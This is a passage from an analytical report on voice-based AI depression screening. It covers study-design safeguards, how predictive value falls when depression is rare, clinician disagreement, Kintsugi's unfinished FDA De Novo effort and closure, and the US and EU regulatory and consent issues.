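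Abramenko and colleagues used Kintsugi recordings from about 34,000 Americans in all 50 states. About 12% were Black and 17% Hispanic, and the training and test groups had similar mixes. The model's J was 0.42, no higher than in the German diary study, which had 284 people. But the Americans talked about neutral subjects and the Germans about their week, so the larger dataset may have made up for a harder task.

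### Rules for designing and reporting studies

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist of what a paper on a clinical prediction model should report. Reviewers use PROBAST+AI to judge whether such a study is likely to be biased. They answer questions about its participants, predictors, outcome and analysis, and rate the model's development separately from its evaluation. The table applies both tools and two rules of study design to problems in published work.

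| Safeguard | What it would have caught | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | The 16 DAIC-WOZ papers too vague to check for leakage | A biased study that describes itself clearly |
| PROBAST+AI | The 18 voice features chosen on the same veterans used for testing | A shortcut no reviewer suspects, such as Ellie's follow-up questions |
| Holding out whole sites | Pooled models that recognised the corpus, with AUCs below 0.5 on a new one | A difference found at every site, such as patients having less education |
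| Registering the cut-off in advance | Cut-offs that best separated the WhatsApp test groups | A model that ranks people badly at any cut-off |

Holding out sites and registering the cut-off are stronger safeguards than a checklist because they change the result, while a checklist changes only what readers can see. Registration also takes little effort. The thyroid study fixed its model before testing it at a second centre. It then chose the cut-off using only development patients, taking the one with the highest J among those with a sensitivity of at least 75%. Deciding in advance can also expose failure. Schreynemackers and colleagues set a standard for their personal models and then reported that none had met it.

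### A fair test of a remedy

To test a remedy properly, researchers would train two versions of a model, one with the remedy and one without, and run both on the same patients at a site that contributed no training data. They would fix both cut-offs before the test. If the remedy involves local recalibration, they should recalibrate on patients outside the test and use those same patients to set a new cut-off for the version without the remedy. Otherwise, they could credit a complicated method with a gain that a new cut-off alone would have produced.

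Studies of transfer would ideally report sensitivity and specificity separately for groups such as men and women, older and younger patients, and speakers of different languages, because an average can hide a group for which the model fails. A change meant to improve transfer can also raise the average by helping only the largest group. *Robust Speech and Natural Language Processing Models for Depression Screening* (2024), which covers more than 11,000 speakers, reports results for subsets of the test data without retraining or tuning the models for each one.

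None of the speech remedies described here has passed all three parts of this test. Measuring sensitivity to within 10 percentage points in each of four groups would take about 1,900 patients at a site where 13% are depressed, nearly seven times as many as in E-DAIC.

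## What happens when these tools are taken into clinics?

A clinician who sees an alert wants to know how likely the patient is to be depressed. This probability, the positive predictive value, falls as depression becomes rarer among the people tested, and depression is much rarer in family practice than in most speech studies.

### What a flag means

The best speech results that Maran and colleagues pooled were a sensitivity of 0.84 and a specificity of 0.83, from studies in which 46% of participants were depressed on average. At that rate, 460 of every 1,000 people tested are depressed. The test correctly flags 386 of them (0.84 × 460) and wrongly flags 92 of the 540 others (0.17 × 540), so 81% of the people it flags are depressed.

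Suppose a family practice runs the same test on everyone who comes in, and 8% of them are depressed. That is close to the 8.6% that Mazur and colleagues give for major depressive episodes in the United States. Of 1,000 patients, 80 are ill. The test finds 67 of them and raises 156 false alarms, so only 30% of flagged patients are ill. For any share *p* of ill people, the formula is

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

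A patient whom the test clears is well 98% of the time, but 92% of the patients were well to begin with.

The practice could instead hand out the PHQ-9, which takes a few minutes. At the usual cut-off of 10, *Psychometric evaluation and community norms of the PHQ-9* reports a pooled sensitivity and specificity of 0.85 against semi-structured interviews, slightly below the figures in the COMISA paper.

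| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged people who are ill, if 46% are ill | Flagged people who are ill, if 8% are ill | False alarms per 1,000, if 8% are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, pooled best | 0.84 | 0.83 | 81% | 30% | 156 |
| Speech, pooled worst | 0.63 | 0.60 | 57% | 12% | 368 |
| Kintsugi's voice tool | 0.71 | 0.74 | 70% | 19% | 244 |
| PHQ-9 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 83% | 33% | 138 |

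The best speech results look almost as good as the PHQ-9, but the comparison favours speech. Researchers scored the PHQ-9 against interviews, and only 10% of the people in that pool had major depression, according to *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They scored most speech models against questionnaires such as the PHQ-9, whose mistakes then come on top of the model's own. If a model agrees with the PHQ-9 at 0.84 and 0.83, and responds only to what the PHQ-9 measures, its sensitivity against an interview is

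0.85 × 0.84 + 0.15 × 0.17 = 0.74

By the same reasoning its specificity is 0.73, and at 8% only about 19% of the people it flags are ill.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Mental Health Screening Tools After Mild Traumatic Brain Injury* tested the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire in 499 patients with mild brain injuries. Its sensitivity was 0.86 and its specificity 0.83, nearly the same as the best speech results. Judging by the reported figures, about a fifth of the patients were depressed. Of those who scored 10 or more, 57% had depression.

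The questionnaire can also perform poorly in new populations. In a review of 27 validations from 12 African countries, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy*, its sensitivity ranged from 0.27 to 0.95. But a patient and a doctor can go through the nine answers together and see where a score came from. A voice score also can't replace the ninth answer, about thoughts of death or self-harm, which may need a response the same day.

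Voice tools are attractive because clinics seldom use the PHQ-9 questionnaire. Mazur and colleagues cite estimates that doctors screen for depression at fewer than 4% of primary-care visits, though the share of patients screened in a year must be higher, since nobody needs screening at every visit. A clinic could run a voice tool on everyone and give the PHQ-9 only to the people it flags or can't classify. Suppose that 13.1% of patients would score 10 or more, the proportion that Brody and Hughes found among Americans, and that the tool has Kintsugi's published accuracy and gives no answer for one person in five. Of 1,000 patients, about 460 would still fill in the questionnaire. The other 540 would skip a short form, but the tool would wrongly clear 30 of the 131 patients with high scores, nearly a quarter.

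### Healthy volunteers make a test look better

The figures in the table are calculated as if sensitivity and specificity were the same in a clinic as in a study. Both usually change, because the ill and well people seen in a clinic differ from those in the study.

Suppose a voice model gives healthy volunteers an average score of 0 and patients with marked depression an average of 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. At a cut-off of 1, it flags 84% of the patients and clears 84% of the volunteers. In a family practice, depressed patients with milder symptoms might average 1.3, and well patients, some of them in pain or grieving, might average 0.5. The same cut-off now flags 62% of the depressed patients and clears 69% of the well ones. If 8% of the practice's patients are depressed, only 15% of those the model flags have depression.

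Companies have also used this flattering design. For an early pilot, Kintsugi recruited 132 people and aimed for an even split between those with and without depression or anxiety, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Study*. It ran its model on recordings of the diagnostic interview, in which people talk about their symptoms. A later pilot, described in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pilot Study*, sought about half "depressed" and half "healthy" participants. An even split measures sensitivity and specificity efficiently, provided that the participants without the condition resemble the people a clinic would test.

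The first pilot also excluded people with multiple sclerosis, Parkinson's disease, stroke or brain injury because these conditions might produce a false signal of depression, but a clinic can't exclude these patients.

### How often clinicians agree

Researchers treat a clinician's diagnosis as the truth, but clinicians often disagree about depression. In field trials of the DSM-5, two clinicians separately interviewed the same patients, and their agreement on major depression had a kappa of 0.28. Maran and colleagues call the agreement "strikingly low". Kappa compares the actual share of agreement, pₒ, with the share that chance would produce, pₑ:

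κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

If two clinicians each diagnose depression in 20 of the same 100 patients, they would agree on 68% of patients by chance (0.2² + 0.8²). A kappa of 0.28 means that they agree on 77%, mostly patients whom both consider not depressed. Of the 20 patients whom the first clinician diagnoses, the second would diagnose only eight or nine. If the first clinician's diagnoses were the reference standard, the second would have a sensitivity of 42% and a specificity of 86%, which is worse than many published models.

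Such disagreement also limits the score of a perfect test. Suppose that half the patients are depressed, and that each clinician is equally reliable and makes unrelated mistakes. Each is then right with probability

(1 + √κ) / 2

which is 76% when kappa is 0.28. A model that always knew the truth would therefore match one clinician's diagnosis only 76% of the time.

Grace Chang, the founder and chief executive of Kintsugi, made a similar argument to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. According to the FDA transcript of a public meeting on 6 November 2025, she said that the kappa for the SCID-5 interview was 0.28 and that even a perfect model would reach only 75% sensitivity and specificity. But the clinicians in the field trials interviewed patients in their usual way, without the SCID, whose set questions should improve agreement. With a kappa of 0.6,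 the limit would be 89%. Researchers can also raise the limit by having another expert settle disputed cases, a process Kintsugi had discussed with the FDA. A score of 75% could come from a very good model tested against a noisy reference standard or from a mediocre model.

### Kintsugi's attempt

Kintsugi, a Californian company founded in 2019, wanted to screen for depression during ordinary calls. Chang's slides for the FDA meeting, *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, describe software that analyses 20 seconds of speech while a patient talks to a clinician or care manager, then prompts the clinician to ask further questions.

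The main published evidence is the study by Mazur and colleagues, most of whom worked for the company. They recruited people through social media, paid them $5 and asked, "How was your day?" Of the 85,530 people who enrolled, 14,898 remained in the analysis. Most of the others failed the eligibility checks, but 6,574 people, nearly a third of those eligible, had unusable recordings. The tool gave no result for one in five of the remaining people, so a little over half of those eligible would have received an answer. Recordings made during a clinic's calls might be better or worse.

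The tool flagged 74% of women with high PHQ-9 scores but only 59% of men with high scores. Among people without high scores, it correctly left 69% of women and 84% of men unflagged. Youden's J is 0.43 for both sexes, so the model was about equally informative for each, but the single cut-off was too high for men. Recalibration could probably fix that. The paper also describes using the same people to tune and evaluate the model, so the published accuracy may be somewhat too high.

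No similar device was legally marketed in the United States, so Kintsugi aimed for the FDA's De Novo pathway, a route for new types of device with low to moderate risk. The requirements set for the first product of a type, such as clinical testing and monitoring after sale, also apply to later ones. Chang's slides list four one-hour preliminary meetings with the agency, one a year from 2022 to 2025. The meetings covered the reference standard in 2022 and 2023, the minimum acceptable sensitivity and specificity in 2024, and evidence of usefulness to clinicians in 2025.

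The pivotal trial compared the tool with the SCID-5 in up to 1,000 English-speaking adults. Its design, described in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study*, was better than that of the pilots. Everyone had to report some disruption to daily life, such as missed appointments or trouble concentrating, which would have made the well participants harder to tell from the depressed ones. People with voice disorders, strokes or certain neurological diseases were still ineligible. According to BiotechHunter's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study*, the trial began on 27 March 2025 and the company planned to finish on 30 November.

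Kintsugi seems never to have published results, and it closed in February 2026. In her closing letter, *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, Chang says the company had spent $30 million and would release its core work to the public.

### Did the company file its application?

Accounts conflict on how far Kintsugi got in the FDA's De Novo process. In an awards entry published by Digital Health Hub, the company described its De Novo as "pending", and Chang's slides mention a trial "in its FDA De Novo submission". Her closing letter says that the company had navigated the path of De Novo clearance, which readers could easily take to mean that it had completed the process.

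The evidence suggests that Kintsugi never filed with the FDA. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) refers to an "upcoming" De Novo submission, and the timeline in the slides lists only preliminary meetings. The trial was due to run for more than three weeks after the FDA's meeting. Hart's article for The Verge, *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* (2026), which includes comments from Chang, reports that the company ran out of money while waiting for its final submission. *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, states that Kintsugi "never even got to file".

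The agency never had a finished application to judge, so it never rejected the tool. Its delays may still have contributed to the closure.

### The founder's case and the regulator's

Chang told the FDA that screening takes place at only 4% of visits, so even if the tool gave no answer for 35% of patients, a result for the other 65% would be 15 times better. The 35% was hypothetical, and the rate in Kintsugi's published study was 20%. But the software Kintsugi later released includes an example with a limit of 35%, so the company evidently considered that rate acceptable.

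Her comparison covers only the number of results, but a clinic also needs to know how many are right. If 1,000 patients each visited once and 8% were depressed, a tool with the 75% sensitivity and specificity that Chang mentioned would find 39 depressed people and raise about 150 false alarms, with 35% of results withheld. Giving the PHQ-9 at 4% of visits would find about three depressed people and raise about six false alarms. Chang is right that the tool would find far more depressed people, roughly 14 times as many, but the clinic would also have to assess 27 times as many well people.

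Chang also objected to the pace, and her message to the agency was "Don't let the pursuit of perfection delay the delivery of progress." Each round of discussion could take 100 days or more, and payment was uncertain even for authorised products. *4 Years in Limbo*, a newsletter account by Nico, gives her figures as more than $16 million spent seeking clearance and another $1 million to $4 million needed to finish. Hart adds that government shutdowns slowed the process, and that Chang turned down an offer of about $50,000 a week in exchange for $1 million in equity.

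At the same meeting, Jay Gupta, who helps run the division that reviews such devices, said they can harm people when the information is wrong or a user misreads it. Either can lead to a missed crisis, a wrong diagnosis or unsuitable treatment. Gupta's colleagues also want to know exactly what a tool is for, since detecting new cases, following known patients and predicting relapse need different tests. Kintsugi's trial tested only the detection of new cases, although Chang also described using the tool to follow patients over time and to compare how quickly each therapist's patients improved.

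Hart reports another complaint, that the rules force companies to freeze models they would otherwise keep improving. The FDA has partly addressed this by letting companies get advance approval for planned changes, such as retraining on more data, if they explain how they will test them. It issued final guidance on these "predetermined change control plans" in August 2025, probably too late to help Kintsugi.

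Other speakers thought the FDA was too lenient. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, said the agency had cleared digital mental-health products on limited evidence, and warned that companies could use an authorisation to defend themselves when a product harmed someone. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research wanted randomised trials for AI mental-health devices.

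Authorisation would not have guaranteed Kintsugi's survival either. Innolitics points out that Pear Therapeutics had three authorised products for addiction and insomnia and still went bankrupt in 2023, with $12.7 million in revenue and $136 million in expenses. Insurers want evidence that a product works in ordinary care. That evidence is expensive to collect, and the trials for authorisation don't provide it.

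### The released model

Anyone can now download Kintsugi's model under a licence that allows commercial use. Its documentation on Hugging Face, *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, lists limits that the company's presentation did not convey. Chang had told the FDA that the tool was "language-agnostic", but the documentation restricts it to recordings of one person speaking English. It also recommends at least 30 seconds of speech and warns that noise may reduce accuracy. In a real call, a program would first have to separate the patient's voice from the clinician's.

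The documentation also says that the model uses only the acoustic properties of speech. But in the cloned-voice experiment by Abramenko and colleagues, who built the model, accuracy fell when everyone read the same words, which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

Nicholas Cummins, a speech researcher at King's College London, told Hart that open releases often lack the detailed records of training and testing that regulators expect. He thought companies were more likely to use the model as a starting point and add their own data and validation. Hart also raised the concern that employers or insurers might run the model on people's calls. Chang replied that the organisations with the most reason to misuse it face the highest barriers to deploying it, and that underuse was the more realistic risk. That may be true of a large insurer with a legal department, but a small call centre would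 face few practical barriers.

### Other products and their legal status

In the United States, the law treats the same algorithm differently depending on what its maker claims for it. The FDA's Gioia Guerrieri gave examples at the November meeting. An app that offers daily motivational tips is not a medical device. An app that offers people with a diagnosed anxiety disorder a "skill of the day" is technically a medical device, but the agency chooses not to enforce the rules because the risk is low. An app that delivers computerised therapy for a psychiatric disorder needs review before sale.

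Innolitics describes three ways companies avoid review. They sell a tool for general wellness, present it as decision support that falls outside the definition of a device, or add a disclaimer that it is not for diagnosis or treatment. Sonde Health, for example, sells what it calls a "mental fitness" tool, which scores a person's voice on any device with a microphone. But HCPLive's *A Voice Detecting Depression* describes it as a way to identify depression from the sound of a voice.

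Lighter rules have let products reach vulnerable people. More than 80 schools in the Cincinnati area used Clairity, an app that transcribed and analysed counselling sessions to judge students' suicide risk. The Cincinnati Enquirer reported in *AI startup featured in Enquirer investigation vacates office, shuts down website* that the app's maker, Clarigent Health, had left its office and taken down its website by early 2025, two months after the newspaper investigated the company. A school that relied on the app would then have had nobody to ask about past scores.

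The FDA has authorised a few digital aids for psychiatric assessment. Gupta named aids for measuring symptoms related to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and for helping to diagnose autism in children, but none for depression or PTSD. Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a tracker run by the maker of a mental-health app, counted 1,614 authorised AI devices in September 2026, none of which used generative AI for a mental-health condition. A voice classifier like Kintsugi's isn't necessarily generative, so one could still have been authorised.

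The same distinction applies to watches. The sensing studies used consumer watches from Garmin, Apple and Samsung, and the researchers built their own depression models. A company can show people their sleep and steps as wellness information, but if it claimed that the same data revealed depression, the FDA would probably treat the software as a diagnostic device. Gupta's definition of such devices includes those that analyse measurements from wearables.

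### The European Union

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that provides information for a diagnosis is a medical device, and an independent body must assess nearly all such software before it is sold. As in the United States, whether the rules apply depends on the maker's stated purpose, so a wellness product can fall outside them.

The AI Act of 2024 adds rules on emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data such as the voice or face. It bans this in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. It is unclear whether the Act counts depression as an emotion, since it includes sadness but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. However, the European Commission's guidelines on the ban read the medical exception narrowly, and give a system for detecting depression or burnout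 at work as an example of what remains illegal. An app like Clairity would therefore face serious legal difficulty if it analysed students' voices in a European school.

Outside workplaces and schools, the EU AI Act requires organisations that use emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it. The Act classes both emotion recognition and medical software that needs an independent assessment as high-risk, but the main duties for high-risk systems had not yet taken effect at the end of 2026.

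The rules on emotion recognition would not cover a system that reads only a transcript, since written words are not biometric data. This is odd, because the words usually reveal more about depression than the voice does.

### Analysis that the patient can't see

Kintsugi presented its tool as "invisible to the patient". Nobody has to fill in a form, and patients who don't know that software is scoring them have no reason to speak differently. But they also can't refuse the analysis or correct a wrong score.

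Kintsugi's awards entry describes an analysis of more than 16,000 recordings from a health provider's clinical call centres, intended to estimate how many callers the tool would have flagged. The analysis also included the callers' diagnoses, past PHQ-9 scores, age, race and veteran status. A person who agrees to a recording "for quality purposes" would hardly expect the provider to use it to look for a mental illness. Some American states, including California, require everyone on a call to agree to the recording, but this is separate from consent to a psychiatric assessment.

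European data-protection law treats health information as a special category, which organisations may process only on certain grounds, such as explicit consent or the provision of care. A hospital could perhaps rely on the provision of care, but it would normally still have to tell patients what it was doing with their data. Gupta asked the FDA's advisers whether patients know which of their data a device uses, particularly when they wouldn't think of their voice or typing as medical information.

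A short announcement at the start of the call and a way to opt out would solve much of the problem, but they might also change the results. Everyone in the published Kintsugi study knew that researchers would analyse their voices, and people who object to that would not have volunteered. If those who opt out are more often depressed, or more worried about a diagnosis reaching an employer, the tool would miss people it is meant to find.

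### Do patients fare better?

Flagging a patient helps only if the clinician acts on the flag, the patient accepts help and the treatment works. Mazur and colleagues note that the US recommendation to screen adults for depression applies where adequate follow-up is available. Accuracy studies don't measure whether these steps happen. In Kintsugi's second pilot, for example, the researchers did not tell participants the tool's prediction or their SCID result. *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2024) came closer to ordinary care by testing a speech and language model within a large American health system, but the test was retrospective, so the model's scores could not have changed anyone's treatment.

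The closest thing to evidence of benefit was Chang's account of Dreavita, a behavioural-health practice that used the tool in a few hundred visits. She said that close to 45% of its new patients had been dropping out after the first visit and that the tool cut this by about half, but she gave no comparison group. She also said the practice had begun telling new patients how many visits a given therapist's patients usually needed before they felt better, which might keep people coming back regardless of the tool's accuracy. In another of her examples, the tool flagged depression at the first visit of a veteran who had come for PTSD, but the two conditions occur together so often that guessing depression might well have been right too.

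None of these studies randomly assigned patients to care with or without the tool, which would be needed to show a benefit. Such a trial would need to be very large. If the tool found 36 more depressed people per 1,000 patients than current practice does, half of them started treatment, and treatment raised their chance of recovery from 30% to 45%, fewer than three additional people per 1,000 would recover. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 37,000 patients in each group, far more than the 1,000 in Kintsugi's final trial.

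A more efficient design would run the tool on everyone but show clinicians the results for only a random half of the flagged patients. Under the same assumptions, researchers would have to test about 31,000 people but follow up only the 6,000 or so whom the tool flagged.
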